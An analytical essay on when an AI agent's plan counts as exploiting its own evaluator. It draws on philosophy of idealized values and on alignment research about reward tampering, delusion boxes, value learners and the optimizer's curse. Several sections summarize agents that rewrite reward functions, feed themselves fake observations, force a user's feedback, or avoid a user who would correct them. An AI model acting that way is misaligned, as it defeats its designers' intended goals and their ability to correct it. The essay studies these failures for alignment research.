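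The proposal also covers mistakes that the other standards handle badly. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a man about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano knows that the money would save several lives if he gave it to charity. He has the facts, but if he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away. In another, a woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, so she keeps paying to swap her vacation for one in a city she prefers. On reflection, she would put the cities in a consistent order.

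In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner disagreed with Hebbar, replying that human values are shards "all the way down, and all the way up", with no sophisticated utility function alongside them. This reply disputes a claim about psychology, and Turner admitted that Hebbar may not have meant to make that claim. One commenter on the essay agreed that no such function exists in anyone's brain, but argued that it could still be computed from what is there. Idealized values would then be like the ten-thousandth digit of a number that someone has defined but never calculated.

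#### Can anyone approximate values they don't know?

Dai found the proposal tempting but raised three difficulties. He didn't know what his idealized utility function was and had no specification of CEV that he would consider safe to optimize for, so he asked what approximating it could mean. He had first read about CEV in a blog, and wondered what he had been doing before that. He could also change his mind and decide that CEV was a bad idea.

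An agent can approximate something it doesn't know. Consultants estimate profits that nobody knows yet, and Smith and Winkler define an option's true value by an analysis that nobody will ever carry out. The agent also doesn't need to know what the thing is called, just as people told the time by shadows long before anyone defined the second.

In those cases, however, the estimate is connected to the quantity being estimated. Forecasters eventually see the profits and learn which methods work, and shadows move because the sun's position changes with the time of day. Nobody has ever observed a verdict of their own idealized values, so nobody can check whether their scores have been getting closer to those values. Hebbar could answer that the definition provides the connection, because the idealization starts with the agent's present evaluations and improves them. But that answer depends on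 what counts as an improvement, which is what Hebbar asked Dai.

Dai's third difficulty leads to the same conclusion. If he can reject CEV as a bad idea, he must be judging it by some other standard, which would be his real one. A defender of CEV might say that rejecting it would be one more step in his idealization, but then the idealization has to include the choice of how to idealize.

#### Why idealize at all?

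In his 2005 article “Why Idealize?”, the philosopher David Enoch asked what reason anyone could have for preferring idealized desires to actual ones. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument to answer it. In Enoch's opening example, someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge their watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if whatever the watch showed were the time simply because the watch showed it, every reading would be right, and nobody would have this reason to charge the battery.

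Anyone who accepts premise 1 is in the same position as the person with the second watch. If the scores constitute the agent's values, no repair can make them more accurate, because that would require values that don't depend on the scores. Enoch criticizes the view that desires create value but only improved desires count.

Enoch considers other reasons to idealize desires. Idealized desires may give more plausible answers than actual ones, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more in its favor, since many different theories could be adjusted to give the same answers. People also trust their preferences more when they have fully imagined the options, but Enoch replies that they do this because they assume that value is already there to be discovered. He makes an exception for theories that openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that several of the best-known idealizers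 offered their theories as revisions of this kind, which limits how much Enoch has shown.

Sobel's main reply is that there is a fact for the idealization to get right, but it is about the option, not its value. A researcher testing which ice cream someone likes best might clean the taster's palate between samples, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavors. These steps give the taster an accurate impression of each flavor, and the researcher doesn't need to know which flavor should win to take them. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig the answer would choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

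I think this answers Enoch's charge that idealizers have no reason of their own to idealize. But it supports less than Hebbar needs. The man who wants a piano might change his mind if he had an accurate picture. The woman with circular preferences may already know exactly what each city is like, so an accurate picture wouldn't obviously help her decide which to put first. And it doesn't help with a quirk in a scorer that already receives a complete and accurate description of the outcome.

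It may also be impossible for one person to have an accurate picture of everything. In earlier work, Sobel gave the example of first kisses. Someone who has had many of them can no longer know what another would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

#### Which idealization?

If information isn't enough, someone has to choose the rest of the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three ways to do it.

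The procedure might be the same for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, but a mind that held it all would be nothing like a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favorite world consists of light bouncing around intricate tiny machines. This being says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but it can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. It may have seen something precious, or its values may have gone wrong. The result could also depend on the order in which it learned things, if reading one book before another leads to different values. And full information doesn't determine how to settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake.

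The procedure might instead be the one the agent favors now. However, people have conflicting views about how to reflect, as they do about other things. This option would also make those views infallible. But someone who now favors a method of reflection might reasonably reject it after learning that it would lead him to stop caring about his children.

The remaining possibility is to let the idealized agent choose the procedure, but this is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one the best voting system would elect. We could require only that the agent a procedure produces approve of that procedure, but this is too easy to satisfy. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

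These problems matter especially for exploits, because reflection is a kind of search. An agent that reads every book and considers every argument will find some that change its values through a quirk in how it responds to arguments. We would like to exclude those changes from the idealization. Carlsmith considers testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, as it would for a speaker who could convince people of anything. But people also become attached to whatever hometown they grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. Some arguments might also corrupt an agent's values through their particular content, and the test would miss them.

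One reader suggested proceeding in small steps, each approved by the agent that the previous step produced. The agent would fix the most obvious problems first and leave the harder choices to a wiser version of itself. This avoids a leap to an alien mind. But the reader conceded that even the early steps involve value judgments and could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

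Perhaps most reasonable procedures would lead to the same values. Nobody knows whether they would, but the standard can still be useful if they agree only in part. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, or to torture cats. If nearly every plausible idealization of an agent would reject a plan, calling the plan an exploit is fairly safe. Where they disagree, “the agent's idealized values” doesn't refer to any one thing, and the score has no definite error. (A bad value that survived every idealization would raise a different problem, since this standard would count it as correct.)

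### What the evaluator is for

The last candidate takes the standard from the evaluator's history. In the 1980s, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tried to explain how a state inside an organism could be wrong about something. Dretske discussed aquatic bacteria that can't survive much oxygen and contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downward toward the north, so bacteria that follow it swim away from the oxygen-rich surface. A bar magnet held nearby can send them toward the surface instead, where the oxygen kills them. If the function of the internal magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent the surroundings when the bar magnet is near.

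A score is wrong if the evaluator rates something highly that evolution or training did not shape it to rate highly. This standard applies to perfectly informed evaluators, and to agents that never reflect or feel regret.

The magnets' function is hard to identify. Dretske saw that it could just as well be to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. The magnets would then be working perfectly beside the bar magnet, and the bacteria would merely be in an unlucky place. Millikan's solution was to ask what the rest of the organism needs from the signal. Following the magnets helped the bacteria's ancestors survive only when it led them to water with little oxygen, so the signal is about where that water is.

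The same uncertainty arose with the agent whose designers rewarded it for holding up pictures of diamonds. Adapting Millikan's approach, we could ask what the reward depended on. If the designers tested every stone in a laboratory and rewarded only diamonds, we have a good case that the evaluator's function concerns diamonds. If they judged by eye, the reward depended on how the stones looked, whatever the designers intended. Since every reward depends on some test, a determined skeptic can always say that the evaluator's function is to favor whatever passes that test.

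Even when the function is clear, the agent may have no reason to care about it. Our taste for sweetness presumably evolved because it led our ancestors to nourishing food. It fails at that function when someone enjoys a drink with a calorie-free sweetener, but the person has made no mistake by their own values and can be glad of the failure.

An agent might adopt the function as a goal. A commenter on Turner's essay imagined value-child moving to a tropical island, where his lessons are on video and his grandmother bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. The habits that kept him working at school no longer help. But he can work out that their function was to make him work hard, and then adopt hard work as an explicit goal and watch for new distractions. Another commenter replied that some existing part of the boy must favor adopting that goal, or he wouldn't do it. If so, the history of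 his habits matters to him only because something in his present evaluator gives it weight.

### One plan under six standards

To see how far the standards diverge, suppose the diamond agent finds a plan to fill ten warehouses with coated glass beads. Its detector gives each bead three points and each diamond one. The agent correctly predicts every atom of the beads. In training, its designers tested every stone in a laboratory and rewarded only real diamonds, and coated beads never appeared. The detector's scores are the agent's only evaluations.

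| Standard | Is the bead plan an exploit? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | No, because the prediction is correct | A predictor that reported diamonds |
| Hindsight | No, because the finished beads score three points each, as expected | A different evaluator inspecting the warehouses |
| Regret | No, as long as the detector stays the same | Retraining that lowered the score for beads |
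| Second-order endorsement | No verdict, because the agent has no attitudes toward its own scoring | A desire to be guided only by, say, crystal structure |
| Idealized values | It depends on the idealization | The method of reflection, or the order of its steps |
| Function | Yes, because training rewarded only diamonds | Designers who judged stones by eye |

The designers could also retrain the agent to like beads even more, and it would then regret every diamond it had made. As for idealization, more information would change nothing, since the agent already has all of it. A procedure that made the agent's scores fit a simple rule might treat the beads as a fluke and lower their score. But it might also show that the detector had always responded to a certain pattern of reflected light in diamonds, which the beads show more strongly. The agent would then conclude that it had been undervaluing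 beads.

The plan is clearly an exploit only in light of the evaluator's function, and nothing in the agent values that function. A jeweler with the same quirk might also prefer the beads, but she would have reasons to distrust that preference. She wants to sell real diamonds, remembers other times her eye misled her, and would rather not be swayed by a coating. These reasons all come from evaluations other than the one that favors the beads, and the diamond agent has no other evaluations.

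## When the evaluator has the last word

The diamond agent that prefers glass beads has a terminal evaluator, meaning the agent has no further standard for judging it. If premise 1 is true of any agent, it should be true of this one. But an evaluator can be terminal in two ways. The agent may value the score itself, as evaluation-child does, which makes it a grader-optimizer. Or it may value the outcomes that its evaluator scores highly, and have no deeper reason for scoring them that way. With the same detector, an agent that values outcomes wants warehouses full of beads, while a grader-optimizer wants a high reading and would give up the beads for anything that produced a higher one.

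### How the two agents choose

The difference shows once a plan can change the evaluator. Let *W*(*p*) be the predicted outcome of plan *p*, as before, and *U* the agent's present scorer. Write *U*ₚ for the scorer the agent will have after carrying out *p*. A grader-optimizer that cares about its future scores picks the plan that maximizes

*U*ₚ(*W*(*p*)),

while an outcome-valuing agent picks the plan that maximizes

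*U*(*W*(*p*)).

The two formulas give the same number for any plan that doesn't change the scorer. Two agents with the same search and scorer may therefore behave identically for years, until they find a way to change the scorer.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move, it receives a score between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its scorer with one that always returns 1.

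Suppose each score counts 0.99 times as much as the one before it, so scoring 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If good play scores 0.5 on average, it is worth 50 in total. To a grader-optimizer, the command is worth 100, the most any plan can be worth. An outcome-valuing agent judges the same future by its current scorer. It foresees that once any position satisfies it, it will play badly, perhaps averaging 0.1 by that scorer. The command is then worth about 10, compared with 50 for good play, so the agent keeps playing chess.

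Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a constant maximum score is always optimal for an agent that judges the future by whatever scorer it will have then. They also prove that if an outcome-valuing agent starts out choosing optimally, any later version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original scorer. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will leave its utility function alone if it modifies itself only for a definite gain. The proof by Everitt and colleagues is stronger because it covers agents that break ties in any way.

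Evaluation-child is a slightly different case, because he wants a high rating for the plan he is considering now. The outcome-valuing agent computes the same rating, *U*(*W*(*p*)), but evaluation-child has no reason to want the prediction *W*(*p*) to be accurate.

These proofs cover changes to the scorer but not to the information it receives. The chess agent's scorer repeats the last score it received through the interface. If the agent could rig the chess program to report victories, even its current scorer would give that future the highest possible rating.

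### AIXI and the delusion box

Theorists usually study this problem with variants of AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI starts with no information about how its environment works or what earns reward, so it treats every computable possibility as a hypothesis. A hypothesis that takes an *n*-bit program to write down gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI drops hypotheses that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can earn more reward on average across all computable environments when they are weighted this way, although another agent may earn more in a particular environment. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer could do the calculation.

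AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of what it observes. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is therefore a model only of agents that maximize an external reward signal, and extends the theory to other utility functions.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what such agents would do if they could control their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent takes an action in the world and writes a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions, and assumed each had explored enough to suspect the box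 existed.

The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 in its observations. It can program the box to replace that number with 1. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and *r* the reward it expects per step without using the box. Trying the box is worth more than *P*. Not trying it is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if we suppose that a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

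*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from ordinary work needs to be about 67% sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. Suppose a sequence of three observations would count as success, but achieving it through work in the world takes ten steps. Using the box is better if *P* is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128, so this agent will use the box even if *P* is only 1%.

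The result follows from Ring and Orseau's definition of the goal as a test on the agent's observations, though it may seem surprising for an agent that receives no reward signal. The agent passes this test whether it sees a real warehouse full of diamonds or programs the delusion box to show it one. An agent that judges the future by its present scorer can therefore still enter the box, if the scorer's input is what the agent sees.

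A third agent's goal is to predict its observations correctly, so it programs the box to show it something predictable. Only the fourth, whose goal is knowledge, has no lasting use for the box. It learns most from observations that rule out many hypotheses about the world, and nothing from a program it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than theorems, and treat the box as a stand-in for any shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. They write that an agent that takes such a shortcut "is just doing its job" from its own perspective, but will probably fail at the task its designers wanted done.

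### Scoring the world instead of the observations

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed applying the scorer to the agent's model of the world. An agent that has worked out that a mine holds 200 diamonds, and knows it has set the box to display 5,000, would then score the mine at 200.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this in a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. The agent can see only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to what it sees. If its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in a goal area, it does best by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. But the agent could also remove the fakes, and to predict what it would see then, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. If its reward depends instead on its beliefs about the real diamonds,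 the fakes earn it nothing.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) extends the idea to an AI that learns human values and might raise its score by corrupting their source. Hibbard proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another time. An AI that judged future outcomes by what people want today would not raise its score by making them easier to please later.

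### Value learners

All of these agents have a definite scorer from the start. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function it should maximize and treats its experience as evidence. It values an action *a* at

Σ *P*(*h* | *a*) Σ *P*(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*),

where the first sum runs over possible histories *h* and the second over candidate utility functions *U*. In words, the agent asks how likely each history is, how likely each utility function would be given that history, and how good the history would be by that function. *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs. You follow your best guess and try to find out more. Tricking her into saying that she already has everything she needs would not help.

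Whether the agent sees it that way depends on *P*(*U* | *h*), its rule for what counts as evidence. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely that it should make rocks or diamonds, and it can make either ten rocks or two diamonds. If it asks its user and gets an honest answer, its expected utility is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. It could instead force the user to say "rocks". If its rule accepts a forced statement as true, it will then be certain that it should make rocks and expect a utility of 10. If its rule treats a forced statement as no evidence, the chance that it should make rocks is still one half, so making ten rocks has an expected utility of only 5 and asking the user is better.

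In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) sets out conditions under which some agents would manipulate their own learning in this way, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a value learner will want to influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative. That could still be unpleasant for the user, since forceful interrogation might be informative.

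The value learner's current best guess about what to value is an approximating evaluator, so the learner has good reason to correct it. The final standard for those corrections is its rule for evidence. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to them, and its designers have to supply that part of the rule. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept.

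### Judging by the current reward function

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. He had it evaluate possible futures with its current reward function, as an outcome-valuing agent does. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and compare it with other designs in another gridworld. One setting determines whether each diamond in the goal area earns +1 or −1, and another does the same for rocks. The agent can flip either setting by standing on a certain tile. If it visits the user, the settings change to the user's intended values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the settings wrongly favor rocks.

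| Design | Best behavior by the agent's own calculation |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function, and foresees that a new function would change its later choices | Avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function, and plans as if that function would guide all its later choices | Makes no effort to avoid the user, who corrects the settings, then collects diamonds |
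| Learns the intended reward function from the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user does so because a correction would lead it to collect fewer rocks. The next design in the table gives the user what they want because it plans on the false assumption that it will keep collecting rocks after meeting the user, so it has no reason to stay away.

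Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report an experiment in a similar world, where the agent could push around the words that stated which objects earned reward. At first diamonds earned reward, but the world contained more rocks than diamonds. A standard reinforcement-learning agent quickly learned to change the rule so that rocks earned reward, and then collected rocks. An agent that followed the current rule didn't tamper with it. It received less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

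None of this helps if the reward function was bad to begin with. An agent guided by the detector that rewards beads would protect the detector, ignore the delusion box and fill the world with beads.

### What these agents can still get wrong

An agent with a terminal evaluator can still be wrong. If it values outcomes, it can make mistakes of fact, as value-child would with his brain surgery, so step 3 of the four-step argument holds only if the agent's predictions are right. A grader-optimizer that cares about future scores can also mispredict those scores. Step 3 is certain to hold only for an agent like evaluation-child, who wants a high rating for the plan itself and gets it as soon as he considers the plan.

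Agents can also fail because their scores are inconsistent. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks into the goal area for a while and then, when its reward function changes, removes them to make room for diamonds. At each step it does what its current reward function rewards most, but it could have collected more rocks or more diamonds by sticking to one of them throughout. We don't need a further standard to call this a failure, because the agent could have done better by either of its own reward functions.

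The same thing can happen when the scorer stays fixed but its input changes meaning. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and its predictor records this as (0.9, 0.1). After an update, the predictor lists the states in the opposite order and records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scorer that still reads the numbers in the old order will favor the opposite behavior, even though the world hasn't changed.

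Finally, a plan may destroy the evaluator. How bad that is for the agent depends on what it values. A grader-optimizer that wants high future scores loses all of them. Ring and Orseau consider what happens when the environment can overwrite an agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code survives, so it only has to protect its code. They argue that, under simplified conditions, its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

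An outcome-valuing agent may have no objection to its own destruction. If the diamond agent could leave behind twice as many beads by melting itself down, its present scorer would rate that outcome higher. But in their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores how changes to itself will affect its later choices is indifferent to those changes. Such an agent might destroy itself for no gain by accidentally damaging its own circuits, which its own scorer would usually rate as a disaster.

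### Whose failure is it?

All of these are mistakes an agent could regret by its own scores. The bead plan isn't one of them if the agent predicts the beads correctly, and neither is the delusion box for an agent that wants reward, though the designers of both agents would still be unhappy. In the 2022 debate, several researchers argued about whether such an agent is still working against itself.

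Charles Foster, a participant in the debate, claimed that a grader-optimizer works at cross purposes with itself, and that even an agent with bad goals should give up grader-optimization on reflection. Rohin Shah replied that this makes sense only if the agent thinks its evaluator might be mistaken. To think so, the agent would need some other part that judges by something besides the evaluator. An agent needn't have such a part, and Shah called it a "type error" to speak of the evaluator's errors without one, because no one has said what the scores should have been.

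Shah's example was AIXI, whose reward comes from outside. Shah didn't think AIXI would serve its own interests better if it stopped trying to maximize reward. An AIXI-like agent that has programmed the delusion box to give it a reward of 1 at every step can only lose reward by going back to work.

Shah also defended Bill, a character in a quiz by Turner, who wants to believe that he has made a lot of diamonds. Shah saw nothing incoherent in this goal. Bill won't be upset to learn that he has no diamonds, since he never set out to make any. He might still worry that if he put electrodes in his brain, the person who enjoyed the feeling of success would no longer be him, so he might study neuroscience and consciousness first. Shah compared this to a diamond-making AI that worries about impurities in its stones.

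Foster conceded, "True. I claimed too much there." Foster had been picturing an evaluator whose predictions could be wrong. I think Foster was right to concede, because if an agent has no view beyond its evaluator, we can't call it self-defeating without applying someone else's standard. That establishes step 4 in its narrow sense for a grader-optimizer that correctly predicts its scores, but it doesn't show that the agent is useful to the people who built it.

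#### A second thing to get right

Turner said that the charge of working at cross purposes had been about the whole system, including the humans. Foster similarly argued that to get diamonds from an outcome-valuing agent, designers have to make it care about diamonds. To get them from a grader-optimizer, they have to make it care about an evaluator's output and also find an evaluator that gives its highest scores only to plans that produce diamonds, whatever plans the agent thinks of. Turner said that an agent that truly cares about diamonds will make them, but an agent that serves an evaluator which truly cares about diamonds may fool the evaluator instead.

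Foster added that a grader-optimizer has a motive to manipulate its evaluator even when everything has gone according to plan. Shah objected that if everything had gone according to plan, the evaluator would be perfect and the agent couldn't manipulate it. Foster meant a plan only to choose an evaluator and build an agent that serves it, while Shah's plan also required the evaluator to have no exploits.

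Shah granted that an approach with one problem is usually better than an approach with that problem and a second one. But he thought both problems came from a deeper one, the difficulty of judging an AI's plans accurately. Designers who misjudge plans during training will reward the wrong ones and instill the wrong values, while designers who can judge plans accurately already have the reliable evaluator that a grader-optimizer needs. Shah called this argument loose, because solving 80% of the deeper problem might be enough to instill good values, but a reliable evaluator might require solving 99%.

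Shah also challenged Foster to describe a grader-optimizer disaster that had no counterpart for an outcome-valuing agent. In one example, an AI built to maximize evaluations hacks its own brain so that it seems to have many diamonds. In Shah's counterpart, an AI was rewarded in training whenever it saw diamonds, so it came to value seeing them and hacks its brain for that reason.

Foster thought the deeper problem was that we don't understand the reasons behind a model's decisions. With that understanding, designers could shape an agent's values directly, even if its plans were too complicated for them to check. They could also use it to catch a grader-optimizer exploiting its evaluator, but the agent would have no wish to keep that safeguard in place. Shah saw one advantage in evaluators. People often don't know what they want an AI to value, and an evaluator can give its highest score to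 a plan that helps them work it out.

By the end, Foster still found outcome-valuing designs more promising but agreed that this wasn't obvious, and Shah said that they had basically converged. Foster's argument gives designers a reason to avoid grader-optimizers, because these have to meet a second requirement and so have another way to fail. The strength of that reason depends on whether instilling a value takes less accurate judgment than building an evaluator that no plan can fool, and neither of them settled that question.

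#### The conflict off-stage

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that an outcome-valuing agent removes the conflict. Suppose Byrnes tries to build an AI that values diamonds as he understands them, and it ends up valuing diamonds as *it* understands them. If the two ideas differ, the AI may find what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds, and Byrnes will see it as an exploit. He considered this the same problem as with a grader-optimizer, where the mismatch is between his idea of a diamond and the evaluator's. In his view, the conflict is still there when the AI has values of its own, but it is "just off-stage", so nothing in the system seems to be in conflict while we forget that the programmer exists.

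Turner replied that an agent can differ from someone without searching for their errors. In his exchange with Shah, Foster argued similarly that an agent whose values differ from ours has no special interest in plans that it rates highly and we rate poorly. It would accept a plan that we also rated highly just as readily, and it has no reason to make the difference larger. Shah answered by rewriting Foster's paragraph to describe a grader-optimizer. That agent doesn't care about the gap between evaluations and diamonds either. It wants high evaluations, and would accept real diamonds if they scored as well as anything else.

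Shah is right that neither agent wants errors for their own sake, but Turner identifies a real difference in what they have reason to study. A grader-optimizer's success depends on how its evaluator arrives at a score, so the evaluator's quirks are among the most useful things it could learn. An agent that values diamonds would gain more from studying geology. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner contrasts an agent that picks a bad plan by accident with one that is "actively looking for plans to fool" its evaluator.

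Byrnes's point still holds, because a search can select for differences that nobody is looking for. We can treat the agent's score for a plan as the plan's worth to the designers plus a difference. If the two parts vary independently and by the same amount, the plan the agent picks will on average be worth only half its score to the designers, just as when the difference was an estimation error. The designers would have preferred the plan that was best by their own values, but they still do much better than with a random plan.

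Turner was optimistic about such differences. He suggested that an AI with Shah's present values would be about as good as one with Shah's idealized values, so an agent's values needn't be perfect. That may be true if the differences are never very large. But if a few plans score extremely high by the agent's values and are worth nothing to the designers, as the bead plan might be, an agent that searches widely enough will probably choose one of them. In doing so, it will only have been looking for more of what it values.

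## How an agent can use its evaluator to correct its evaluator

An agent whose evaluator is only approximate has good reason to correct it, but may have only that evaluator to do it with. It isn't obvious how a flawed evaluator could find its own flaws. Hebbar suggested in the 2022 debate that it doesn't have to, because searching is itself an action, and the agent can score a search before running it, as it would any other plan.

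### Scoring the search

As before, Hebbar assumes that the evaluator approximates the agent's idealized values. Suppose the agent considers the plan "search a huge number of plans and carry out the one my evaluator scores highest". To score this plan, it has to predict what the search would select. It knows roughly how its evaluator works, so it expects that a few of the plans would score very high despite being bad by its idealized values, and that one of them would win. Although it can't tell which plan that would be, it expects a bad result, so it gives the search a low score and doesn't run it.

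People reason like this when they write a shopping list at home because they know they shop badly when hungry, even if they don't know which cakes would tempt them.

The evaluator can, without contradiction, give a low score to a search and a high score to the plan that the search would find, because the low score is for whatever plan wins and the high score is for a particular plan whose details trigger a quirk in the evaluator. An agent that turns down the search never sees those details.

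Hebbar explained in the same way why an agent would accept a better evaluator. If the agent predicts that switching to a different evaluator would lead it to choose plans that are better by the agent's idealized values, its present evaluator will score the switch highly. The present evaluator doesn't need to be able to do the new one's job, just as a patient can choose a good doctor without being able to diagnose the illness.

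### Ten plans or a million

Suppose the true values of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator scores these plans correctly. One plan in 100,000 is an exploit, which the evaluator scores at 100 although it is worth −50 by the agent's idealized values. A search through *n* plans contains no exploit with probability 0.99999ⁿ. If *M*(*n*) is the average value of the best of *n* ordinary plans, the winning plan is worth on average

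0.99999ⁿ × *M*(*n*) − 50 × (1 − 0.99999ⁿ).

| Plans searched | Chance of meeting an exploit | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.61 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.20 | 2.71 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 13.0 | −1.3 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 65 | −30 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 100 | −50 |

The agent does best when it searches about 500 plans, which gives it 2.77 on average. Beyond about 7,000, it would do better to pick a plan at random. An agent that knows about the exploits will therefore search far less than one that doesn't. The correspondent in Turner's footnote thought that knowing about the optimizer's curse changes nothing, because the agent should still take the approach it predicts to be best. That is true in the earlier example with normal errors, but not in this one.

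The agent could also stop at the first acceptable plan instead of looking for the best one, an idea Armstrong has discussed. If it takes the first plan that scores above 3, it gets 2.89 on average, slightly more than it gets from searching the best fixed number of plans. If it requires a score above 4, its average drops to −8.8, because only about one ordinary plan in 32,000 scores that high and nearly a quarter of the plans that pass are exploits.

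Suppose someone offers the agent a second evaluator that recognizes 99 out of 100 exploits and scores them correctly. Searching 100,000 plans with it yields 3.84 on average. The most the agent can get from a fixed number of plans with its present evaluator is 2.77, so the present evaluator gives a higher score to switching evaluators than to keeping the present one.

An agent that values the score itself would choose by the third column of the table. It would prefer to search a million plans, because the winner will almost certainly score 100. It would also reject the second evaluator, because the winner of the same search would score only about 14 on average. The two agents may know the same things about the evaluator's flaws, but they use that knowledge in opposite ways.

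### What the agent has to know

An agent that knew all the numbers in this example could do even better by ignoring any plan that scored 100 and searching a million others, which would get it 4.86. The example is meant to represent an agent that has some idea how often its evaluator fails but can't recognize a particular failure. In Turner's example of a plan that contains a malign superintelligence, recognizing the problem would come too late, because thinking the plan through causes the damage.

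The agent also has to predict what its own search would select. One commenter on Turner's essays noted that an argmax agent considers what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it generated plans by method Y. Such an agent will choose an exploit even if it could have correctly predicted the result of using method Y.

A plan's score must also differ from its worth to the agent. For the diamond agent that prefers glass beads, a warehouse of beads is worth exactly the score the detector gives it. The last two columns of its table would therefore be identical, and the widest search would be the best one.

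Lastly, the agent has to judge searches soundly even when it misjudges particular plans. This is quite possible, because an exploit works through its details, and a search described only by its size has hardly any. Errors are also far less likely to decide the outcome when the agent chooses among six sizes of search than when it chooses among a million plans. But the agent loses this advantage if it scores a million methods of searching and takes the highest, because one of them will probably exploit its judgment of methods.

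### Turner's version

Turner rejected the idealized values in Hebbar's account but reached a similar conclusion. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* treats choosing what to think about next as a decision that the agent's shards influence like any other. Someone deciding whether to spend five more minutes on a piece of writing predicts whether the time would improve it, and a desire to learn or rest may also affect the choice. In Turner's sketch of a planner, running a different kind of search is itself a plan, and the diamond shard scores its predicted results.

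Suppose the diamond agent could either think through the plan to simulate a malign superintelligence or look for ways to improve its diamond synthesis. It expects that thinking through the plan would only trick it and that working on synthesis would produce more diamonds, so it works on synthesis. The agent predicts the outcome of each way of thinking, taking into account that it might be fooled, and applies its present scorer *U* to that outcome. It compares the outcomes by how many diamonds they contain, so it doesn't need an idealized utility function.

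This protects an agent against false predictions and being tricked, but not against the bead plan, which its detector would score just as highly in advance. Turner's account doesn't need idealized values because it deals only with errors that some part of the agent would already count as errors. An agent with several shards, like the jeweler, is better protected because one shard may weigh against a plan that another favors.

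Turner doesn't think reflection removes the optimizer's curse entirely. Someone choosing among three research projects may be grumpy while considering the second and so pass over the best one. Turner expects to make some serious mistakes of this kind but not to die from one, because everyday plans rarely exploit a person's judgment to an extreme degree.

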